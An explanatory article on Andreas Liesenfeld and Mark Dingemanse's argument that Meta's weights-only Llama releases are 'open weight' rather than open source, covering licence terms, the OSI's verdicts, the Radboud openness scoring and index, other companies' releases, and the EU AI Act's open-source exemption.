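# Andreas Liesenfeld's critique of weights-only "open source" AI releases such as Meta's Llama

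## What did Meta call open source, and who objected?

Andreas Liesenfeld is an assistant professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, who studies what new language technologies mean for society and regulation. Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, a language scientist at Radboud, argue that an AI model is not open source if its developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data, code and documentation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who wants to run the model needs them, but they do not show how its developer made it. Their main example is Llama, a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has marketed as open source since 2023. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe Llama as "open weight" instead, and call Meta's marketing open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness while withholding what it requires.

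For software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The source code must be available under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets out the conditions, and approves the licences that meet them. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s. The term is hard to apply to language models because no single part of a model corresponds to source code. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) reported that some people consider the training code to be the source, while others hold that the training data matters just as much.

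### The parts of a language model

A developer first gathers training data, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Training code passes this text through the model and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on different data, turns it into something like a chatbot. The process therefore involves two bodies of training data and two sets of weights. Developers may also publish documentation: scientific papers, a model card (a summary of the model and its test results) and a data sheet (a description of the training data). A licence governs what users may do with whatever the developer releases.

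Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined Llama 2 part by part in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. The table shows what users receive, according to their findings.

| Part | What a user of Llama 2 receives |
|---|---|
| Base model weights | Yes, on request to Meta |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, on request to Meta |
| Code | Scripts for running the model, but no source code |
| Data for the first training | None, only a vague description |
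| Data for fine-tuning | None, only a statement that it holds over a million human comparisons of outputs |
| Documentation | A preprint and a minimal model card, with no data sheet and no peer-reviewed paper |
| Licence | Meta's own |

The entry on code needs a qualification because Meta pointed Llama 3 developers to a public repository of code for fine-tuning and deploying the model. Users can therefore train Llama further on their own data, but they cannot retrace how Meta originally trained it.

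Meta had once disclosed more about its training data. Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), an analysis of the Llama 2 release by the open-policy advocate Alek Tarkowski, points out that the paper on the original Llama listed its data sources. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. For Llama 3, it reported using over 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as for Llama 2, with over 5% of the data in languages other than English. It disclosed a little more for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta said that the data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its chatbot, and totaled about 40 trillion tokens for one model and 22 trillion for the other. But Meta did not name the public datasets or the companies that licensed data to it, and the Stanford researchers judged that the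 description lacked the detail an outsider would need to assemble the same data.

### Meta's claims at launch

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, but the argument over the "open source" label began in earnest with Llama 2. In the launch post of 18 July 2023, Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", free for research and commercial use. The company wrote that its "open source approach promotes transparency and access". It also argued that open release is safer because many outside developers can stress-test a model and find its faults quickly. The same post gave a rather short list of what Meta was releasing: "model weights and starting code" for the base and fine-tuned versions.

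Meta (2024) used stronger wording nine months later, on 18 April 2024, when it presented Llama 3 as "our state-of-the-art open source large language model" and called the first two models "the best open source models of their class, period". It also said it was embracing "the open source ethos of releasing early and often". The post's headline, however, used the more careful phrase "openly available". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found Llama 3 no different from Llama 2 in openness.

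### The Llama licence

Much of the early criticism concerned the licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* starts by granting free, worldwide permission to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. Tarkowski thought its core read like a typical open source licence. But the agreement's definitions refer to "Meta's proprietary Llama 2", and several restrictions follow.

The best known of them denies rights under the licence to any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release, unless Meta grants those rights "in its sole discretion". As worded, the clause lets a company that passes the threshold later keep its rights to that version. Meta kept the clause in its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

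A second restriction barred Llama 2 users from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Tarkowski considered this especially harmful to research, because many projects at the time were fine-tuning models on text generated by stronger ones. Meta later relaxed the rule. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, users may train other models with Llama from version 3.1 onwards, provided they give credit. If they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

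Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. Much of it repeats legal prohibitions, such as those on fraud, trafficking and child abuse material, but it also restricts lawful work. Users may not apply Llama to military purposes, regulated or controlled substances, or the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. Meta says in its FAQ, for example, that the policy prohibits an electricity company from using Llama to help manage a city's grid.

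The last restriction came with Llama 3.2 and covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there receive no rights to these models. They may still use a finished product that contains one, and a company based elsewhere may sell such a product in the EU.

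Meta's FAQ also includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta does not answer yes or no. It describes "a bespoke commercial license that balances open access to the models with responsibility", which is a fair summary of the license and claims much less than the launch posts did.

### The finding of the Open Source Initiative

On the day Meta launched Llama 2, Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that it was "not a fully open source system", though he credited Meta with being relatively open. Three days later, in an opinion piece for the technology site The Register titled *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, Vaughan-Nichols (2023) accused Meta of "open source washing" a proprietary model.

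The verdict of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) carried more weight because the OSI maintains the Open Source Definition. Its article *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* finds that the Llama 2 licence breaches two points of that definition. The limit on commercial use by the largest companies breaches point 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the use policy breaches point 6, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. The OSI defends point 6 by arguing that nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove useful. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because no licence stood in the way. Even a duty to obey the law troubled the OSI, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. The OSI did not dispute that Meta might have good commercial reasons for its limits, but it held that a licence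 with such limits is not open source and asked Meta to correct its statement that Llama 2 is.

In a second statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) found the same two breaches in the Llama 3 series and said it also violated "freedom 0", the free software movement's principle that users may run a program for any purpose. The OSI also complained that Meta was "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model". That complaint is too broad for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, because the exclusion applies only to multimodal models and exempts end users. It is more accurate for Llama 4, because Meta trained both released models on multimodal data.

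Both findings rest on the licence alone. The OSI did not mention undisclosed training data in either, and Tarkowski wrote explicitly that, by the standard of 2023, secrecy about data was not a reason to deny Llama 2 the name "open source", though he thought the anti-competitive clauses were. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse instead warn that if the licence alone decides what counts as open source, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, the part of a system that outsiders can least understand, and still benefit from the label.

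Meta has since changed its licensing for at least one model outside the Llama family. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Apache 2.0 is OSI-approved, so the objections under points 5 and 6 do not arise, but the objection from Radboud does not depend on the licence. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) called the release "open-weight", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advocated "open-source" models on the same day.

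### Liesenfeld's work on openness

Liesenfeld works at Radboud's Centre for Language Studies and, besides researching regulation, develops open source software for language research with the Netherlands eScience Center. The work on openness began with ChatGPT rather than with Llama. In July 2023, Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) published *Opening up ChatGPT*, a survey of the models that had appeared as open alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot. They found that many of these models inherited undocumented data "of dubious legality", that few came with their fine-tuning data, and that careful scientific documentation was very rare. The team also ran a public website of the same name to accompany the paper and updated it as new models came out.

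At that point, Liesenfeld welcomed "so many open alternatives" in Radboud University's *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, which names Liesenfeld as lead researcher. Liesenfeld objected mainly to ChatGPT, whose training data outsiders knew nothing about. The team presented the paper at a conference in Eindhoven that opened on 19 July 2023, the day after Meta launched Llama 2. Llama 2 soon joined the tracker, and in *Opening up ChatGPT*, a webinar for the Open Source Initiative (OSI), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse used it as their example of a questionable claim to be open source.

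The 2024 survey, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, extended the method to 40 text generators and 6 image generators, assessing them on 14 dimensions of openness. It quotes Meta's launch posts and says that Meta probably makes the strongest claims to the open source label of any company. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse contributed equally to the paper. In February 2025 they turned the tracker into the European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit public database at Radboud that they maintain with a small team of researchers and volunteers. In the post introducing the index, they wrote that Meta aggressively markets Llama as open source although very little about it is open except the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

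### How the critique reached the public

The survey criticizes the mainstream press for repeating Meta's claim "almost without exception" when Llama 2 and Llama 3 came out, citing headlines from Wired and Fortune that call Llama 3 open source. This is a little unfair for Llama 2, given Lambert's remark in Fortune itself. In 2023, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also reported the Radboud researchers' view that Meta's use of "open source" was misleading.

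The critique reached a much wider scientific readership on 19 June 2024, when *Nature* published a news article on the survey, *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024). Nearly all the quotable remarks in it come from Dingemanse, who said that big firms try "to get away with disclosing as little as possible" and summed up the open-weight strategy as "You don't give a lot away … then you get to claim openness credits". Gibney quotes Liesenfeld once, at the end, on the hope that the work will keep fellow scientists from "falling into the same traps we fell into" when they look for models to use in teaching and research. The article does not explain the traps, but the survey describes one that caught many research teams, who had built studies on OpenAI's davinci models. The company later retired those models, which put the reproducibility of the teams' results at risk.

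Two outside commentators praised the study in Gibney's article. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, said that it cut through "a lot of the hype and fluff", and Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a non-profit company for open technology, called its sliding scale useful and practical. Meta did not answer Nature's questions, though Google and Microsoft did. The article overstates one point when it reports that outside researchers cannot "inspect or customize" open-weight models. Meta's licence permits modification, and Meta publishes examples of how to fine-tune Llama.

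Liesenfeld's own view is clearest in *Towards meaningful open AI* (Liesenfeld, 2024), a short essay signed by Liesenfeld alone and published by Brock's organisation. In it, Liesenfeld defines open-washing as the use of terms such as "open" and "open source" for marketing "without actually providing meaningful insight" into a system's code, data or architecture, and accuses Meta, Mistral and Microsoft of regularly co-opting these terms while "shielding most of their models from scrutiny". Most of the essay's findings restate the joint survey, in places word for word.

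## Why does Liesenfeld say that weights alone are not open source?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would object to the label even if Meta dropped every restriction in the Llama licence. Their argument concerns what people can do with a set of weights, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People who hear that a work is open source expect to be able to inspect it, rebuild it, change it and pass it on.
2. A language model gets its behaviour from its training data and from the code and choices that went into training, and nobody can read these off the weights.
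3. Someone who receives only the weights can therefore run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it or check how its developer made it.
4. A developer who publishes only the weights and calls the model open source is claiming credit for something the release does not provide.

Liesenfeld's argument starts with open source software. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) write that programmers could see how a program worked and fix its bugs, and that users benefited because many people had looked for faults.

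Weights offer much less insight than source code. A programmer can read source code and find the lines responsible for a result, but no single weight stands for a rule or a document. A user who downloads all 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model still cannot look up whether it learned from a particular book.

### What outsiders cannot do

Dingemanse's main argument to scientists is about reproducibility. He told Gibney that work nobody can reproduce is "a hard sell" as science. But reproducing can mean repeating an experiment on the same model or repeating the model's training, and weights are enough for the experiment. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew access to Codex, a model that writes code, with three days' notice. Liesenfeld and colleagues wrote that this undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. Downloadable weights would have prevented this, so the Codex case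 is an argument against closed models and, if anything, in favour of Llama.

Repeating the training, perhaps with one dataset left out to see what changes, requires the data, the code and a great deal of computing power. Dingemanse conceded in June 2024, in a discussion on the OSI's forum titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, that "very few parties" could train such a model themselves. Even if a developer publishes everything, the freedom to rebuild a large model is theoretical for most people.

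Auditing costs far less. Liesenfeld gives the example of LAION, the dataset used to train a popular image generator. Because LAION was public, Abeba Birhane and others could examine it. They found misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes, and their work prompted revisions and retractions. Someone with only the generator's weights might have noticed that it produced offensive pictures but could not have traced them to the training data.

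Training data also matters for judging what a model can do. Passing the bar exam is much less impressive if the model saw the questions in training. Liesenfeld goes further and argues that GPT-4 could effectively take the exam "open book" because its training data was so large. Outsiders cannot confirm this, since size alone does not prove that the data included the questions. But the argument holds as long as outsiders cannot tell whether a model saw the questions, and this applies equally to Llama's test results.

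Finally, outsiders cannot check a model for licensing conflicts unless they know what data its developers used. The makers of Baize, a dataset of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, released it for research only. Liesenfeld and colleagues pointed out that Falcon's developers used Baize in a family of models they advertised for commercial use. Nobody can run the same check on Llama 2, because Meta did not disclose its fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think Meta kept its statement about the data vague to limit its legal exposure. That is plausible, but their only evidence is the wording.

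### How the survey scores a model

Liesenfeld and colleagues began in 2023 with 13 features. The 2024 survey added the model card and arrived at 14, in three areas.

| Area | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | Source code; base model data; base model weights; fine-tuning data; fine-tuned weights |
| Documentation | Code documentation; architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; data sheet |
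| Access and licensing | Software package; API (an interface through which other programs can use the model); licence |

Assessors judge each feature open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), so the maximum score is 14. For base model data, a developer earns the full point if all the training datasets are open for inspection and half a point if only some are. Assessors rely only on what the developer has published. Anyone may propose a judgement with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews it before the team publishes it. Readers can therefore dispute a single mark without rejecting the whole ranking.

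Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all features equally for simplicity and transparency. They accept that other weightings are possible, and that someone who needs to know exactly what a model learned from might count training data more heavily. They also discuss simplifying the results further by adding up the points, sorting models into bands like those on EU energy labels, dividing them into open and closed, or looking at one feature alone. They consider relying on a single feature the most misleading of these options. Almost half of the text generators would look open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful would if judged by fine-tuning.

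### BloomZ, Llama 2 and Llama 4

To demonstrate the method, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared Llama 2 with BloomZ, a chat model from the BigScience Workshop, a large and mostly academic collaboration. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model. It documented in detail the almost 500 datasets used to train the base model, which contain 1.6 terabytes of text and code in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The fine-tuning data is a public collection called xP3. BigScience also provided a data sheet, a detailed model card and several peer-reviewed papers, one of which estimates the carbon footprint of training.

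Meta supplied almost none of this for Llama 2. Neither developer distributed its model as an indexed software package, so BloomZ was not better on everything. Still, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BloomZ "can substantially claim open source status" and that Llama is "at best open weights". In their webinar for the OSI, they called Llama 2 the least open of all "open" models and BloomZ "a paragon of openness". The comparison therefore shows how much two models with the same label can differ in openness, but neither is typical of the field.

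Meta's later releases differed from its earlier ones mainly in the details. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry of September 2025, Meta described the base model's data only in general terms and said nothing about the fine-tuning data beyond assuring readers of its quality. Users had to accept Meta's licence and provide "a large amount of personal information" before they could inspect the weights. The public code covered running the model but not training it, and the assessors found no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or data sheet.

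They did find the Llama 4 model card adequate, an improvement on the Llama 3.1 card, which they had criticized in the European Open Source AI Index for not disclosing the training process. But Llama 4 had no equivalent of the long technical report that came with Llama 3.1, although that report lacked details of the data.

On 27 August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index ranked BloomZ third and Llama 4 86th among more than 120 systems. Two other Meta releases, the speech recognition system Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM, were in the top 20, so Llama's low rank reflects how Meta released Llama rather than a judgement on the company as a whole.

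### A worked example

The table accompanying Gibney's article in *Nature* gives the survey's marks for six models on five of the 14 features. Converted into points, they look like this:

| Model | Code | Base model data | Base model weights | Preprint | API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloomZ (BigScience) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
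| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Orca 2 (Microsoft) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma (Google) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If only the weights count, BloomZ, Mistral 7B and OLMo tie at one point each. The two points that separate BloomZ from Mistral 7B come entirely from code, data and the preprint, which a buyer or researcher would overlook by asking only whether the weights are available.

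These totals come from an extract that omits nine features, including the licence, the fine-tuning data and the data sheet, so they are not the models' full scores. BloomZ's five out of five does not mean it has a perfect score on the full scale, and Gemma and Llama 3 might not tie there.

Mistral 7B's full point for weights also looks generous. Under the survey's written criteria, a model earns it only if its training procedure is also fully open for inspection, and Mistral's other marks suggest that Mistral's was not. The criteria in the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database* no longer include this condition and cover only whether the developer shares the weights.

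### The licence or the missing data?

Critics of Llama often object both that Meta restricts what users may do and that it does not disclose how it made the model. BloomZ and Mistral 7B show that these objections can apply separately.

BigScience released BloomZ's code under Apache 2.0 but its weights under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which prohibits certain harmful uses. The Open Source Definition does not allow such restrictions. Dingemanse (2024) acknowledges that neither BloomZ nor Llama is fully under an OSI-approved licence, yet calls BloomZ's open source claim "well-founded" and says that Llama is not open source "under any reasonable definition". Mistral released Mistral 7B's weights under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict use, but withheld the training data. Dingemanse still puts the model in the same category as Llama, "at best open weights".

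So Dingemanse objects mainly to missing data and code, and does not think the licence alone decides whether a model is open. Under the scoring system, if Meta released Llama 2's weights under Apache 2.0 and removed the access form, the model would gain about two points, with up to one for the licence and half a point for each set of weights. It would still score zero for source code, base model data, fine-tuning data, code documentation, peer-reviewed papers and the data sheet.

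Dingemanse explained this priority on the OSI forum in terms of the free software movement's four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it (1), to share copies (2) and to share changed versions (3). In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Dingemanse argued that BigScience's licence mainly affects freedom 0, whereas Mistral's secrecy prevents people from exercising freedoms 1 and 3. This argument is strong for studying the model but weaker for sharing changed versions, because users may fine-tune Mistral's weights and publish the result, and many have done so.

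The treatment of RAIL is the least settled part of the critique. In 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues gave full marks only for "a true open-source licence". The 2024 survey treated RAIL as equal to OSI-approved licences, and Dingemanse told the OSI forum that it should count towards openness, or at least not against it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 3 June 2024, Dingemanse's reason was that nobody should be free to create "oil spills in our information landscape", which is an argument for preventing harm rather than for openness. The survey even presents RAIL as preferable to Meta's licence because RAIL requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text, while Meta only forbids them to pass it off as human writing.

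Dingemanse soon conceded that BloomZ might not count as open by the OSI's standard. The European Open Source AI Index now recognises only OSI-approved licences, and gives full marks only if they cover the data and training code as well as the weights. An approved licence on the weights alone earns half a point. The revised rule is more consistent and does not weaken the case against Llama.

### Can a sliding scale give a flat answer?

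Liesenfeld said in Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI* that openness has several parts and comes in degrees, rather than being "an all-or-nothing phenomenon". That seems hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement that Llama is not open source. The survey's totals are out of 14, but it sets no minimum score for calling a system open source.

Equal weighting makes the difficulty worse. The two data features and the data sheet are worth only three points together, so a developer could keep all its data secret and still score around 10 out of 14. Mistral 7B earns three out of five in *Nature*'s table with nothing for data, and Dingemanse still rejects the claim that it is open source, so the verdict cannot be based on the total score.

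The claim that weights alone are not open source has to rest on a minimum requirement. Under that requirement, a developer that withholds the data and the code has not released open source AI, however well it does on other measures. Dingemanse came close to saying so on the forum, after the OSI's Stefano Maffulli objected in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that talk of degrees of openness helps open-washers. Dingemanse replied that regulators probably do need a clear line, that the most viable definition would require data, and that the team could easily add a pass-or-fail column to its table, though few models would pass.

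A survey can use both a scale and a minimum, just as a university can grade essays from 1 to 10 and still fail any that the student copied. But this survey would have been clearer if it had stated its minimum explicitly and kept it separate from the score. Where the minimum is set hardly matters for Llama, because Meta provides so little of what any minimum would cover, but it determines whether a release qualifies as open source when the developer publishes its code and describes its data without sharing it.

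### Between "radical" and "homeopathic" openness

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue for "meaningful" openness, which falls between two extremes. "Radical" openness means publishing everything, while "homeopathic" openness is diluted until almost nothing is left, for instance by sharing only the weights. In their account, companies dismiss the radical version as unrealistic and then present the homeopathic one as the only alternative. Meaningful openness might vary with the purpose. Researchers and teachers may need a radically open system, while other users may need one that better protects private data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not specify how much openness is enough, but they consider full disclosure of datasets a key part of it.

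They accept that some data is unsafe to publish. For example, releasing a dataset that might contain images of child sexual abuse before anyone has checked it would cause harm, so they think assessors should examine it in private. But they don't think this excuses a company from disclosure when it has a finished product on the market, especially one it advertises as open source. They also don't claim that openness makes a model harmless or lawful. Liesenfeld and colleagues wrote in 2023 that open data would not settle the copyright questions raised by scraping the web.

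Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that the survey's treatment of data is also shallow: "we are only scraping the surface here". Training datasets are enormous, developers combine and edit them in ways that are hard to retrace, and some train their models in several stages or on conversations with users. They write that even the most open developers in the survey only described their data instead of sharing it directly. This seems inconsistent with the full marks that BloomZ and OLMo received for data, since the written criteria require all of it to be open for inspection.

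According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 10 June 2024, Maffulli pointed to the same weakness by questioning the full marks for data given to OLMo, whose developers had not specified exact versions of their datasets, and to a Pythia-based chat model whose data came with outdated links. Pythia's own developers had trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text that was no longer available, so a model that once met a strict data requirement might no longer do so.

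## Which other companies are accused, and what would they gain?

Meta was the main example in the 2024 survey, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reported similar findings about other large companies. Roughly the bottom third of the 40 text generators came with little besides weights, and models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Some models in this group were barely more open than ChatGPT, which they included as a closed reference point. The highest scores went to OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, BloomZ, and AmberChat from the research group LLM360.

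The survey included any model that its developer described as "open" in some sense, so a low rank is not by itself an accusation of open-washing. Mistral wrote "we have the best open source models", whereas Stability AI called its Stable Beluga model only "open access".

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also feared that corporate releases were drawing funding away from more open projects, and thought that efforts to build truly open models might already be declining.

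### The index in August 2026

The top of the index shows no such decline. On 27 August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems, led by YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, BloomZ, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Of these five, only BloomZ is listed in a version that predates the survey. Most of the best-known commercial models were in the lower half.

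| Developer | Model | Position out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi | 47 |
| OpenAI | GPT OSS | 61 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 |
| Google | Gemma | 83 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 86 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | 96 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 118 |
| Cohere | Command A | 121 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 122 |

The list ranks models without giving scores, so neighbouring models may be tied, and the ten places between Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 may reflect very little difference.

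According to the survey, companies that build on Meta's or Mistral's models inherit their secrecy. That is true of the original training data, but these companies' models need not rank low. The Allen Institute's Tülu, based on Llama 3.1, ranked 33rd, while Llama 3.1 ranked 89th. This is probably because a developer that fine-tunes Llama can publish its own data and code even if Meta does not.

### Mistral

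In August 2025, Dingemanse (2025) wrote that the index's team had got providers such as Mistral, a French company, to switch from the term "open source" to the more precise "open weights". On 2 December, Mistral released Mistral Large 3, and Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company that day of open-washing by conflating the two terms. Liesenfeld found this "jarring" because Mistral had recently signed a letter from the OSI that championed open data as a European value.

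Mistral's own announcement supports Liesenfeld. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) refers to "open-sourcing our models", places Large 3 among the leading "open-source models" and promises customers "the transparency and control of open-source models", though it also calls Large 3 "one of the best permissive open weight models in the world". The technical documentation, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), uses only "open-weight". Mistral had therefore either never fully given up the older term, "open source", or gone back to it.

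Mistral released the whole family under Apache 2.0, so Liesenfeld objected to the missing data rather than the licence. The European Open Source AI Index's April 2026 entry for *Mistral Large 3* lists both sets of weights, the licence and a model card that mostly explains how to run the model. The assessors found nothing for the other eight features, including data and training code.

The entry's model card link leads to a model by another company, MiniMax, and the entry reports no information on hardware, although Mistral AI had stated that it trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Neither mistake affects the finding on data. But Liesenfeld goes too far in writing that proper evaluation is "impossible" without documented data, since outsiders can still test a model on problems its developer has never seen.

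By October 2026 Mistral had changed both its wording and its licence. The headline of Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* uses "open weight", the term the Radboud researchers prefer, but the new licence is more restrictive. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes it as an adapted MIT licence, a standard open source licence, with one exception: companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Other companies may run the model internally or build it into specific functions of a product.

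Mistral used "open source" for a model with an OSI-approved licence and "open weight" for one without. That distinction could rest on the licence alone, so the change of wording does not show that Mistral has accepted Liesenfeld's argument about data.

### DeepSeek

The index's team reached much the same verdict on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called its models "at best 'open weights'". DeepSeek had published weights and fairly detailed technical reports, but not its training data or enough code to repeat the training. They rated it slightly more open than Llama, mainly because its weights and API were easier to access.

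They also suggested a commercial reason for the secrecy. DeepSeek's main advantage may be its carefully filtered data. If so, it can publish its methods without losing that advantage, as long as competitors cannot copy the dataset.

### Two outside assessments

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the testing company Artificial Analysis have both assessed openness independently of the Radboud team.

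Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable releases under the heading "'Open weights' does not mean open source". Mozilla found that none of them provides the "data recipe" that the OSI's definition requires. Mozilla seems to have mixed up two standards. The ten criteria printed with its table come from the Open Source Definition for software and do not mention training data. The requirement for data information comes from the separate Open Source AI Definition, which the OSI published in 2024.

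The sixteen releases do not represent the whole field either. In the introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. Still, the finding supports Liesenfeld's view that a suitable licence is not enough. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence.

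Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025, the day before Mistral released Large 3. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards up to 18 points (six for the weights and their licence, six for the training data, and six for the training method and code) and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. A developer that releases weights under Apache 2.0 and discloses nothing else would score 33. In the 2024 survey, full marks for both sets of weights and the licence come to 3 points out of 14, or 21%.

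OLMo had the highest score at launch, 89, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. Artificial Analysis named OpenAI's gpt-oss as a prominent example of a model with open weights and a permissive licence but little other disclosure. It did not treat a low score as misconduct, arguing that companies can have competitive or safety reasons to withhold information and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. Its findings therefore support the Radboud team's description of these releases, but not the accusation of open-washing.

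### What the EU AI Act exempts

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suspected that companies stood to gain lighter regulation as well as good publicity. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and imposes fewer duties on open source ones. They warned, based on a February 2024 draft, that open source status would let companies avoid detailed technical documentation and provide only a summary of their training content. They expected heavy lobbying over how detailed the summary had to be. They cited fair trade coffee as a precedent, saying that multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had joined the movement and then diluted its standards.

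The adopted Act kept the exemption. The European Commission explains how it interprets the exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the copy published by PPC Land (2025), the duties are as follows.

| Duty | Most providers | Providers of exempt open source models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities | Yes | No |
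| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

Every provider must supply the summary, but the survey misleadingly described it as something open source providers would supply "instead" of documentation. The documentation goes to regulators on request and to business customers, so the public might not see it. The exemption saves a company work and some official scrutiny, but it does not let the company withhold a dataset that a closed competitor would have to publish.

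To qualify, a provider must release the model free of charge under a free and open source licence, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish training data or code. The Commission says it kept the last two duties in the table because such a release may reveal little about the data. A company can meet the test with an approved licence and the weights, which is close to what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned against.

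The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment strengthens the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces those rules, for example by giving it sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

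Enforcement also began on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, and the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 2, 3 and 4, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Would Llama qualify?

Llama's licence would almost certainly not qualify under the Commission's guidelines. According to PPC Land's reproduction of them, the terms that disqualify a licence include a restriction that begins above a certain number of users. The Commission's example uses monthly active users, the same measure as Meta's 700 million threshold.

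An exempt model must also be available to anyone interested, but Meta's terms for Llama 4 give no rights to people who live in the EU. The Commission treats collecting personal data as payment unless the data is used only for the model's security, so Meta's access form may count against it. The acceptable use policy is a less clear obstacle because the guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions. The same allowance might cover BloomZ's Responsible AI Licence.

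The largest Llama 3.1 model would fail even under Apache 2.0, because its estimated training computation is well over the threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens.

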